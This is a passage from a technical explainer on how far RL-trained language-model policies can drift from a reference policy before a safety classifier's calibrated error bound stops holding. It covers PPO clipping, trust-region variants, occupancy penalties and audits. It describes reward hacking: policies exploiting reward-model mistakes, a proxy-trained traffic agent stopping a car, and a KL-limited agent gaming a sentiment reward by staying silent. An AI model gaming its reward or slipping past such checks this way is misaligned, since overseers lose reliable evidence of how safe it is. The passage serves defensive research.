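Weight caps are easier to combine because they multiply. If no update makes any output more than 1.1 times as probable, the cap relative to Q is 1.1^k after k updates. With ε at 0.1%, the bound cε becomes vacuous after 73 updates, so the trust region alone does not limit the total divergence from Q. Real training is unlikely to follow this worst case, since some updates partly cancel others and a KL penalty pulls the policy back toward Q.

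### Resetting the reference

If the developer periodically replaces the penalty's reference with the current policy, the penalty no longer pulls the policy toward Q. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With a penalty coefficient λ, the optimal policy after one round is proportional to Q · e^(r/λ). The next round uses this policy as its reference, so its optimum is proportional to Q · e^(2r/λ). After k rounds, the optimum is proportional to Q · e^(kr/λ), the same as for a single run with the weaker coefficient λ/k.

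In the earlier example where 1% of prompts are hard, ten rounds at λ = 1 produce the same policy as one run at λ = 0.1. The overall false-acceptance rate rises from 0.20% after the first round to 0.90% after the tenth. On the hard prompts, the tenth round moves the policy only 0.09 nats from that round's reference but leaves it 6.5 nats from Q.

Ackermann and colleagues found that resets could nevertheless improve true quality. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same gold-standard design as Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They then used the gold model to compare the trained models' summaries with reference summaries.

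| Starting model | Win rate, fixed reference | Win rate, with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, the training reward was about as high as expected from the shared optimum, but resets produced a higher gold reward. No fixed λ matched this result. Lowering λ from round to round while keeping the original reference helped, but not as much as resets.

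Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the path that training takes. Within each round, the gradient first grows, then shrinks after the reward levels off, and the reward model's errors on the policy's outputs shrink at the same time. They argue that long rounds lead the policy to flat regions, where small parameter changes barely affect the reward and the reward model tends to be more accurate. Their proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which doesn't describe text, and they acknowledge that the reward model can still be wrong in a flat region.

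The advantage did not carry over to a second task, general instruction following judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. Resets won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons for three model sizes, while an ordinary KL penalty won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. The experiments also did not match the theory, because the shared optimum assumes a penalty on KL(P‖Q), but the researchers put the KL estimate in the training loss, which penalizes something else.

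A developer who uses resets and wants to keep the old error bound has to save the original Q and measure the final policy's divergence from it.

### What PPO clipping does

TRPO is expensive to run on large models. In 2017 Schulman and colleagues proposed Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which replaces the divergence limit with a simple rule for each sampled token. If ρ is the token's ratio and A is its estimated advantage, PPO maximizes the sum over tokens of

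min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A).

The clip function replaces a ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and a ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. The objective then uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. GRPO uses the same rule but gives every token in an output the same advantage.

| Advantage | Current ratio | What training does to the token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.2 or below | Pushes it up |
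| Positive | Above 1.2 | Nothing |
| Negative | 0.8 or above | Pushes it down |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | Nothing |

Clipping stops a push once the ratio has already left the range, but it does not keep the ratio inside:

- Before the first update on a new batch, every ratio is about 1, so clipping has no effect, and that update can carry a ratio past 1.2.
- Once a ratio has gone too far, PPO no longer pushes it further but doesn't pull it back either.
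- All tokens share the model's parameters, so updates for other tokens can keep moving the ratio.
- The rule applies only to sampled tokens, and the rest of the vocabulary can change without triggering it.

Wang and colleagues (2020) concluded that clipping does not strictly bound the ratio or enforce a definite limit on divergence, as cited by Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*.

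Even a strict limit on token ratios would allow large changes in the probability of whole outputs. If every token in a 100-token output had a ratio of 1.2, the output would become 1.2^100, or about 83 million, times as probable. This could happen only if no token started with a probability above 83%, but a developer who knows only the limit can't rule it out. At an ε of 0.1%, a limit of 1.2 per token makes the bound cε vacuous once outputs reach 38 tokens. To guarantee a weight cap of 10 for outputs of 4,096 tokens, the per-token limit would have to be 1.00056, with ratios measured relative to Q rather than the previous policy.

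### Bounds for long outputs

The original trust-region guarantee is also uninformative for long outputs. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) calculates the classical bound on the gap between the surrogate and the true improvement for outputs of 4,096 tokens, with policies that differ by at most 10⁻⁴ nats at every token. The bound is 4,096 × 4,095 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1,677, which is too large to be useful because the reward is at most 1. At the same divergence per token, the bound falls below 1 only for outputs of 100 tokens or fewer.

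Much of the excess comes from how the classical argument measures drift in the text written so far, which is by adding up the total variation distance at each token. With a KL divergence of 10⁻⁴ nats per token, Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to 0.0071 per token. Over 4,096 tokens these limits add up to 29, although no total variation distance can exceed 1. Li and colleagues add up the KL divergences first and then apply Pinsker's inequality. The total KL divergence is at most 0.41 nats, so the total variation distance is at most 0.45.

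This change lowers the bound on the surrogate's error from 1,677 to 35. The bound falls to 8.2 if the divergence over the whole sequence is 0.01 nats, and to 4.1 if the total variation distance is also at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 per sequence.

This bound is about 400 times tighter than the classical one but still has no practical use in the example. It guarantees improvement only if the surrogate predicts an improvement of more than 4.1, and the true improvement cannot exceed 1. If the only constraint is a limit on KL per token, the bound falls below 1 at a limit of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ nats, which is 35 times stricter than in the example.

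All of these bounds depend on the largest divergence between the policies at any token, and Li and colleagues prove that bounding the average divergence does not bound this maximum. Suppose two policies diverge by 1 nat on the token after one particular prefix and are identical everywhere else. If the old policy writes that prefix with probability q, the average divergence over whole outputs is q nats. As q approaches zero, so does the average, but the largest token-level divergence is still 1 nat.

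This matters less for a false-acceptance bound based on KL, which needs only the average sequence-level divergence. At 10⁻⁴ nats per token, that divergence is at most 0.41 nats for a 4,096-token sequence. If the old policy is Q and ε is 0.1%, the two-coin bound limits the false-acceptance rate to 11%. The 11% figure assumes a limit on KL(P‖Q), but the paper limits KL(Q‖P), for which the bound is 34%.

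These figures cover a single update that starts from Q. If each update may move another 0.41 nats in the more favorable direction, the permitted rate is 11% after one update, 47% after two and 90% after three. Keeping the rate below 1% would limit the total over all updates to 0.014 nats, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ nats per token.

### Masking a gradient and constraining a policy

Li and colleagues focus mainly on a problem that exists even before an update. Developers usually generate outputs with one program and train the model with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so they compute slightly different token probabilities from the same parameters. The differences can be large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. A tiny rounding error can change which parts the model uses, and a token's probability can then be 0.9 in one program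 and 0.001 in the other.

Their remedy, trust region masking, works on whole outputs:

1. Save the next-token probabilities when the old policy generates an output.
2. Compute the new policy's probabilities at the same positions, and from the two sets calculate the exact KL divergence at each position.
3. If the divergence exceeds the limit at any position, leave the entire output out of the gradient.

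Other methods remove only the offending tokens. Li and colleagues object that this changes the gradient but leaves the two policies as far apart as before, so the improvement guarantee still doesn't hold.

The same objection applies to masking whole outputs, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. There is nothing to mask if the policies are within the limit everywhere, and if they aren't, masking doesn't bring them closer together, so the main bound does not apply. Masking therefore serves as a filter against damaging updates and as a test of whether the limit holds. They recommend checking that at least 70% of outputs pass, although even one rejected output shows that the limit does not hold everywhere.

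They also derive a guarantee that doesn't need the limit to hold everywhere. It subtracts the share of rejected outputs and the sequence-level total variation distance from the predicted improvement. If the reward is at most 1 and 30% of outputs are rejected, the surrogate must predict an improvement of more than 0.3 before any improvement is guaranteed.

In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to solve mathematics problems. Training was unstable with PPO clipping but stable with masking when the limit was either 0.05 nats at any token or an average of 0.001 nats per token. Looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002 nats failed when used separately but worked together. These limits are all much looser than those in the theoretical example. An average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 4.1 nats over 4,096 tokens, which would permit a false-acceptance rate of 68% even in the favorable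 direction.

Masking on the worst token also discards a larger share of long outputs than of short ones. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the limit, 99% of 100-token outputs pass but only 66% of 4,096-token outputs do. Li and colleagues propose variants that use an average over the output instead, to reduce this bias.

To constrain the policy itself, a method has to change the probabilities with which the policy generates outputs. TROLL, a 2025 method that Yao and colleagues describe, does this during training by projecting each next-token distribution back inside a KL limit, which requires solving an optimization problem for every token. The clipped policies of Prinster and colleagues change the probabilities when the finished model generates an output, and their limit is measured relative to a fixed reference policy.

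### Limiting divergence instead of the sampled ratio

Several methods published in 2026 keep PPO's general approach but change the quantity that triggers the limit. Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio of one sampled token is a poor estimate of how far the whole distribution has moved. PPO clips the ratio when a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, a 100-fold increase that moves only about 1% of the total probability. It allows a fall from 99% to 80%, which moves 19% of the total, because the ratio is 0.81.

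Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) blocks an update when the next-token distribution has already moved too far and the update would move it further. Calculating the full divergence takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the change in the sampled token's probability. A more detailed version also tracks the 20 most probable tokens, but it performed about the same.

Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should eventually reach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close, while methods without a trust region collapsed. At most 0.5% of updates caused most of the damage. These updates cut a sampled token's probability by more than 0.5 because the output containing it had scored below average. Blocking only these updates stabilized training.

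These findings suggest that keeping training stable and keeping the classifier's error rate low require different limits on the policy. Training collapsed because probable tokens suddenly became improbable, whereas an error bound fails when the policy starts to produce once-rare outputs often. PPO tightly, though imperfectly, limits how much the probability of rare tokens can grow, and the newer methods deliberately loosen that limit because it slows learning.

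*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate ratio limit for each token based on its old probability. It calculates the limit with the same two-coin reduction that gives the KL error bound, treating the sampled token as one outcome and all other tokens as the other. For a total variation limit d and an old probability q, the highest permitted ratio is 1 + d/q. For a chi-squared limit d, it is 1 + √(d(1 − q)/q). For KL, the highest ratio has to be computed numerically. Under all three, the permitted ratio grows without bound as q approaches zero, so BandPO cannot provide a weight cap.

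Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), from Yao and colleagues in June 2026, keeps DPPO's boundary but shrinks updates gradually as they approach it instead of cutting them off there. When an update would move a token's probability further from its old value, DRPO multiplies the update by 1 − (change in probability)/(limit). This halves the update halfway to the limit, cancels it at the limit and reverses it beyond the limit, which moves the probability back toward its old value.

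The difference is large for rare errors. Suppose a single token decides whether a model writes the stored-answers program from the earlier example, and its probability is 0.05%. The table shows the probability at which each method stops pushing it higher on one batch. It uses Yao and colleagues' limit for DPPO and the developers' recommended limit for BandPO, with BandPO's KL measured from the old policy to the new one, as in TRPO.

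| Method | Limit | Probability at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ratio of 1.2 | 0.06% |
| BandPO | 0.05 nats | about 5% |
| DPPO | Change in probability of 0.15 | about 15% |
| DRPO, at DPPO's limit | Change in probability of 0.15 | about 15% |

A single update can overshoot these values, so none of them is a strict maximum. One batch could raise the false-acceptance rate about 100-fold under BandPO and 300-fold under DPPO before either method's limit took effect.

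As training methods, all three did well. The main tests used AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, and sometimes other competitions:

- **DPPO** learned faster than GRPO in five large experiments and reached higher final scores, while the methods it competed with often became unstable.
- **BandPO** raised average accuracy over GRPO for all four models tested, from 37.4% to 40.4%, 17.6% to 22.0%, 49.0% to 51.4% and 44.1% to 47.4%. In the 3-billion-parameter model it also kept outputs more varied.
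- **DRPO** matched or beat the best alternative in all six settings. Ordinary KL and total variation penalties did worse than DRPO in the settings where Yao and colleagues compared them.

The role of the boundary in the DRPO results is unclear. Yao and colleagues report using a boundary of 12.5 in their experiments, but a probability cannot change by more than 1. Either this number is on a different scale from the formula, or the policy never reached the boundary. They also found that training with no trust region did well in some of the six settings but lost accuracy in three, in one case from 25% to 17%.

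These mathematics tests used rules to check answers, so they provide almost no evidence about false acceptances. Only Qi and colleagues also trained against a learned reward model, which a policy can exploit. DPPO reached a higher reward than GRPO for both models they tried, and one of them won about 80% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark with a separate automatic judge. That result suggests real improvement, but some of the higher training reward could also come from exploiting the reward model's mistakes more, and the benchmark does not measure how often this happened.

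Qi and colleagues also found that the choice of reference point can decide whether training succeeds. Many programs measure the trust region from probabilities that the training program recalculates, instead of the ones the model used to generate the outputs. Switching a stable version of DPPO to the recalculated probabilities made it collapse. The reference point therefore has to move with each new batch to keep training stable, but the error bound requires measuring from Q throughout. A developer who needs both stability and the bound has to limit each update as well as the total distance from Q.

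## Policies that act over many steps

So far, the policy has given one answer to each prompt, and the classifier has judged each answer separately. An agent, such as a robot or a language model that operates software, takes many actions in a row, and each action affects what it sees next. Small changes in its choices can lead it into situations that the calibration set hardly covered, where the classifier may be much less accurate.

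Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in each attempt at a task (an episode). It starts in familiar software, where 0.01% of its actions are false acceptances. It can also open an unfamiliar program. Opening it is harmless, but the agent then stays there until the episode ends, and 20% of its actions there are false acceptances. P differs from Q only in how often it opens that program.

| | Q | P |
|---|---|---|
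| Chance of opening the unfamiliar program, per action in familiar software | 0.01% | 1% |
| Share of all actions taken in the unfamiliar program | 0.5% | 37% |
| False-acceptance rate per action | 0.11% | 7.3% |

At any single step, the two policies' action probabilities differ by less than one percentage point, but the false-acceptance rate rises about 67-fold. Averaged over P's steps, the KL divergence between the action distributions is only 0.023 nats. Using that number in the two-coin bound would give an incorrect limit of 1.4%. The bound requires the divergence between the policies' full sequences of states and actions, and comparing their actions state by state omits differences in which states they reach.

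One way to include that change is to use the occupancy measure, the share of steps at which a policy is in a given state and takes a given action. All the earlier inequalities apply to it:

| Divergence between occupancy measures | Value | Bound on P's false-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.3 nats | 28% |
| Chi-squared | 27 | 17% |
| Largest weight | 74 | 8.1% |

Another way is to treat the whole trajectory, meaning all the actions and observations in an episode, as a single output. If the environment reacts to a given action the same way under both policies, the environment's probabilities cancel in the importance weight. The weight is then the product of the ratios of action probabilities at each step, and the KL divergence is the sum over steps, here 2.3 nats. This bounds the fraction of episodes in which an event occurs. Q opens the unfamiliar program in 1.0% of episodes, so the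 two-coin bound allows P to open it in up to 64%, and P actually opens it in 63%.

Calibration also has to count episodes rather than actions, because actions within an episode are not independent. Thirty episodes supply 3,000 labelled actions, but 74% of such calibration sets would never include the unfamiliar program. If none of the 30 episodes contains a false acceptance, that supports a limit of 10% on the share of episodes that contain one, but not a limit of 0.1% on the share of actions that are falsely accepted.

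### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use occupancy measures to limit how far optimizing a proxy reward can reduce the true one. They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy, here Q, visits. The two rewards may disagree completely in states that Q rarely reaches. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than Q. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

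Let each gain be the average reward under P minus the average under Q, and let σ be a reward's standard deviation under Q. For any P that visits only states and actions Q can also reach, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under Q, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. What remains has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average can rise by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) when the policy changes, so any further proxy gain must come from the true reward.

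The theorem applies to a classifier if acceptance is the proxy and acceptability is the true reward. In the first section's example of 1,000 outputs, with 5 false acceptances and 105 acceptable outputs rejected, the correlation between the two is 0.625. If P draws from Q until the classifier accepts an output, the theorem guarantees that the share of acceptable outputs rises from 90% to at least 95.3%. The actual share is 99.4%. The weight cap for the same policy is 1.25, which limits false acceptances to 0.63%. This bound is much tighter because it depends directly on the low rate of false acceptances, while the correlation also depends on the far more common wrongful rejections.

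The theorem also leads to a training objective, the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²). If training raises the right-hand side of the inequality above zero, the true reward has improved. But for every r below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which a better policy exists and the right-hand side never exceeds zero. Developers also have to estimate r from labelled data, and their estimate will be too high if the calibration set misses rare, severe disagreements between the two rewards.

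### Why penalizing average action divergence fails

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty on the average divergence between action distributions cannot guarantee any improvement in true reward. The result holds for KL, chi-squared and every other divergence in the same family, however the penalty is scaled.

Their example depends on two rooms. The true reward is 1 in the first room and −1 in the second, and the proxy reward has the signs reversed. The agent can move from the first room to the second but cannot return. Elsewhere the agent's choices make no difference and the two rewards agree, which keeps their overall correlation positive, at 0.5 in this version. Each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, so the effective horizon is about 100 steps.

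If Q leaves the first room with a probability of 1% per step and P with 2%, P's average proxy reward is 0.083 higher and its true reward 0.083 lower. The average action divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the episode is ten times as long and both leaving probabilities are ten times smaller, the reward differences stay the same but the average divergence falls to 0.00003 nats. So any penalty on average divergence that is fixed in advance will be smaller than the proxy gain if the episode is long enough.

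The result does not extend to a penalty on total divergence. The total over the steps that matter is about 0.03 nats in both versions, so a penalty on it would not disappear as episodes get longer.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with each kind of penalty in five environments:

- **Traffic:** autonomous cars help to regulate a highway merge. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short commute. A policy trained on the proxy alone stops a car on the on-ramp, so that highway traffic never has to slow down.
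- **Pandemic:** the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- **Glucose:** the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient, and the proxy emphasizes the cost of the insulin instead of the patient's health.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants on a small grid. One square makes every plant look watered.
- **Language model:** a 1.4-billion-parameter model answers prompts. A reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

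The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty coefficient for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Q | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
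| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | same as action |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than Q. Action penalties prevented the large losses, but the resulting policy did only about as well as Q in the pandemic environment and slightly worse in the glucose environment. There, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to Q in its actions, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Occupancy penalties that compared states and actions together improved on Q in all four environments where they were tested. A chi-squared penalty on states alone did worse than the action penalty in the traffic environment, with a result of −2.18.

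A developer should expect lower reward than the table shows, because the researchers chose each coefficient by the true reward it produced, which a developer cannot see. In traffic, halving the best coefficient for the occupancy chi-squared penalty made the results erratic, and halving it again lowered the median to about −54. A coefficient equal to σ_proxy is large enough for the theorem to apply at any correlation, but it gave −1.85 in traffic and −12.20 in the pandemic environment, barely above Q.

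The language-model row has no separate occupancy results because the two kinds of divergence are equal when each prompt gets one response. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. In the language-model experiment, models trained with the chi-squared penalty beat the starting model 52% to 54% of the time in all five runs, according to a separate automatic judge. With the KL penalty, the range was 12% to 54% because one run ended in reward hacking.

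That comparison may make chi-squared look better than it should. The KL runs put K3 in the training loss, and Shah and colleagues found that this placement penalizes the wrong direction of KL. The chi-squared estimate restricts outputs that are rare under Q even when it is placed in the loss.

A newer test suggests that occupancy penalties can also block good changes. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) trained three agents in each of several grid environments: a safe one whose training was frozen, one that exploited the observed reward, and one trained on the true reward. It found that in many cases no penalty coefficient would rank the third agent first.

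For example, suppose the observed rewards are 10 for the safe agent, 20 for the exploiting agent and 12 for the agent trained on the true reward. Suppose also that the exploiting agent diverges from the safe agent by 3, and the true-reward agent by 1. The true-reward agent outranks the safe agent only if the penalty coefficient is below 2, and outranks the exploiting agent only if the coefficient is above 4, so no coefficient ranks it first. This is consistent with the theorem, which protects against a loss of true reward but does not guarantee a gain.

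### Estimating occupancy divergence

Nobody can compute an occupancy measure exactly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell P's states and actions from Q's. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run both policies and collect their trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator on the two sets. A perfect discriminator's output, d, would equal the logarithm of the occupancy weight.
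3. Estimate χ² as the average of e^d − 1 over P's steps.
4. Subtract a penalty that grows with e^d from the reward at each step, and update P.

In the glucose environment, where the researchers could calculate the true ratio, the discriminator's output was close to it. That accuracy is enough for training, but the estimate is not a guarantee. If P visits a state missing from Q's sample, the discriminator has no data to distinguish a weight of 1,000 from a weight of 1,000,000. The policy also trains against the discriminator, so it may find states where the estimated weight is too low, just as it finds a classifier's mistakes. Retraining every round reduces this risk but does not remove it.

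The method also deliberately discards the largest weights. Because e^d can become enormous, Laidlaw and colleagues limit the penalty and drop the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimate χ². Suppose 1% of P's steps have a weight of 1,000. These steps add about 10 to the true χ², but trimming removes them all. At an ε of 0.1%, the error bound would appear to be close to 0.1% when it should be 10%.

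A developer of a language-model agent can avoid using the discriminator by recording the probability of every token the agent writes. These probabilities determine the trajectory's weight exactly, as long as the environment behaves the same under both policies.

### When the reference policy is an imitator

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL limit that keeps P close to Q may not keep P close to the people whose behaviour Q learned to imitate. Suppose the people never take a certain action and Q takes it 1% of the time. Q is still an excellent imitator, with a divergence of 0.01 nats from the people to Q. If P is identical to Q, it has zero divergence from Q but infinite divergence from the people.

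Their main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator, which predicts people's actions by averaging over many hypotheses, with more weight on simpler ones. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that makes identical predictions until some new kind of event occurs and then predicts reward-maximizing behaviour. Until that event, no data can distinguish the two, so the imitator has to keep some probability on both.

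An optimized policy can exploit this by waiting for the event and then acting as the second hypothesis predicts. If that hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe than the first, it has about a millionth of the weight, and following it adds at most about 14 nats of divergence in total over the rest of the agent's life. More training data would help only by making new events more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

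This doesn't contradict the two-coin bound, which already becomes vacuous at 14 nats if the behaviour has a probability of one in a million under Q. A developer cannot assume ε is zero just because no person would behave that way. The relevant ε is the imitator's, and an ordinary calibration set is far too small to detect a probability of one in a million.

The theorem is about an ideal learner that no computer can run, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, an agent wrote the teacher's lines and an unmodified copy of Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward came from a classifier that rated how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers built the agent's network so that its KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a fixed total of either 10 or 20 nats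 per episode.

The agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored this as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. After a few silent turns, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was about as common as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more common at 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. A separate language model judged the original Mixtral's conversations better than those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and better than those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

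The experiment used one old model and one crude reward, and it did not test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is simple in general. But it shows how an agent can use its divergence on a single change that then sustains itself. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to limit the total divergence instead of the divergence per token. The error bound also depends on the total.

One proposal is to replace the imitator with a pessimistic one from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. The pessimistic imitator keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10% and another gives them 60% and 40%, the pessimistic imitator gives them 60% and 10%. The remaining 30% is the probability that it asks a person for help.

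If the hypotheses that the pessimistic imitator keeps include the true description of the people it imitates, it never gives an action a higher probability than those people would. Any limit on a policy's KL divergence from the imitator then also holds for its divergence from the people, and the policy still cannot take an action they would never take.

The drawback of this method is that it needs human attention. The theory guarantees that requests for help become rare, but it allows the request rate to fall as slowly as t^(−0.34), where t is the number of steps, which would mean about 14,000 requests in the first million steps. Cohen and colleagues also expect the limit to hinder performance well beyond the human level, and they say nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator at a practical scale. They are reluctant to recommend a simple ensemble of models where mistakes could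 be catastrophic.

### Carrying a threshold through a policy update

All these limits compare probabilities, so they are uninformative once P reaches states that Q never visits. A method from control engineering compares trajectories instead. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) studies controllers that rely on a learned model of a physical system and add a safety margin to allow for the model's error. To set the margin, engineers can run the current controller, record the largest model error on each trajectory, and choose a threshold that should cover, say, 90% of new trajectories.

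But a new margin produces a new controller, which follows different trajectories with different model errors. In one of the paper's examples, the system is safe while its position is positive, and the learned model reverses the direction of the controls. The calibration controller happens to move the system upward, so every calibration trajectory is safe. The new controller uses the resulting threshold as its margin and pushes harder in the direction the model wrongly predicts is safe, so every trajectory leaves the safe region.

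The method sets the new margin by adding an offset to the measured threshold. The offset must be large enough to cover any increase in a trajectory's model error caused by the change of policy. It depends on the new margin, so the two have to be solved for together. In the simplest version, the offset is κ times the change in margin. If the measured threshold is 2.0, the old margin was 1.5 and κ is 0.3, the new margin is 2.21, because 2.0 + 0.3 × (2.21 − 1.5) = 2.21. The method then collects new trajectories before the next update, so each calibration only has to hold for one policy change.

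The offset is valid only if the true system, the learned model and the controller are all Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input. All trajectories must also stay within a known, bounded region. Even then, the constant in the guarantee grows exponentially with trajectory length, because small differences can compound at every moment.

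In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aimed to keep the model error within the margin on 90% of trajectories. Calibrating once kept it there on 67%, recalibrating without an offset on 87%, and the full method on 99.8%. No version hit an obstacle, so the test supports the statistical guarantee but doesn't show that the offset prevented collisions. Calibrating once was enough in a simpler test that involved balancing a pendulum.

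It's hard to see how the method could apply to a language-model agent. Changing one character in a command can make it delete a directory instead of a file, so no useful Lipschitz constant exists.

### When the environment responds to the new policy

The trajectory bound allows the environment to react to each action, provided it would react the same way if Q took that action. The bound fails when people or other systems change their behaviour because the policy has changed. For example, users may bring harder tasks to a more capable agent, and attackers may study it to find requests that its classifier misjudges.

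The KL divergence between trajectory distributions is the sum of a part due to the policy and a part due to the environment. A penalty, cap or trust region controls only the policy's part. In the medical example, if users start sending only medical prompts, the error bound rises from 0.1% to 1% even if P is identical to Q. If an attacker finds a prompt on which Q usually produces false acceptances, there is no useful bound.

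Cohen and colleagues limit the maximum KL divergence between P and Q over everything the agent might observe, so P has to stay close to Q however the environment behaves. This is stronger than limiting the average, but it still gives no error rate if the environment changes, because nobody has measured how often Q fails in the changed environment.

Statisticians study such feedback as performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the data it describes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues cite a 2025 method, performative risk control, that handles this feedback by calibrating repeatedly as the data change. Their own guarantee does not cover such feedback because they assume the physical system follows the same laws under every controller.

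## Checking the finished policy and deciding when to recalibrate

Every bound so far relates two policies, Q and P. It applies to a product only if people labelled outputs from Q and users receive outputs from P. A policy includes everything that affects the probability of an output, so two systems with identical model parameters can be different policies.

### The audit

A developer can check a claimed error rate in five steps:

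1. Look up which policy produced the calibration set, including its parameters, system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every user's message), sampling settings and inference software. Check that the labellers received a random sample of its outputs.
2. Record the same details for the deployed policy, and confirm that the classifier and its threshold have not changed since calibration.
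3. Check that users' prompts still come from the source that supplied the calibration prompts.
4. Draw new outputs from the deployed policy and calculate the weight of each whole output, or show from the way the policy works that no weight can exceed a certain cap.
5. Apply the inequality that matches the evidence: cε for a cap, or the two-coin bound for a limit on KL(P‖Q). For ε, use the upper confidence limit.

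Sampling settings can move a policy further than training does. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable one. Suppose people labelled outputs sampled at temperature 1, but the product runs the same model at temperature 0. If the top token has probability 90% at every position, a 500-token answer made of those tokens has probability 0.9^500 under Q and 1 under P. The divergence is 53 nats without any training, and the bounds are vacuous.

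Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens at each position, up to a total probability such as 95%. If only the product uses it, no token's P/Q ratio exceeds 1/0.95, but over 500 tokens that still allows a divergence of up to 26 nats. If only the calibration used it, the product can generate outputs that had zero probability under Q, and the divergence is infinite. A changed system prompt is easier to handle because the developer can calculate P's probabilities with the new prompt and Q's with the old one, so the weights include its effect.

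Changes in what users ask are harder to account for, because they can't be estimated from the model's probabilities. If 2% of prompts are of a kind missing from the calibration set, every answer to them could be a false acceptance, which would raise a bound of 0.2% to 2.2%. Similarly, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* that calibrating prediction sets on an old distribution lowers their guaranteed coverage by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions.

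Rounding differences between programs can destabilize training, and they also affect the audit. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) measured a divergence between two such programs that persisted throughout training at a common 16-bit precision, then reduced it to zero with matched arithmetic routines. A consistent difference of 0.001 nats per token changes the calculated weight of a 2,000-token output by a factor of about seven. A developer should therefore calculate each policy's probabilities with the program that generated its outputs.

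*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists some less obvious causes of mismatch. A program may report probabilities that differ from those it used to draw the tokens. Retokenizing saved text may give a different sequence, so saving the tokens themselves is safer. Some training systems also discard or delay outputs according to their reward or length. If a labelling system dropped 3% of Q's outputs for being too long, the true ε could be about three percentage points above the measured limit.

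### Why a sampled KL can mislead

Developers usually estimate the KL divergence by averaging the log weights of outputs drawn from P. This estimate is correct on average, but a single sample can miss nearly all of the divergence.

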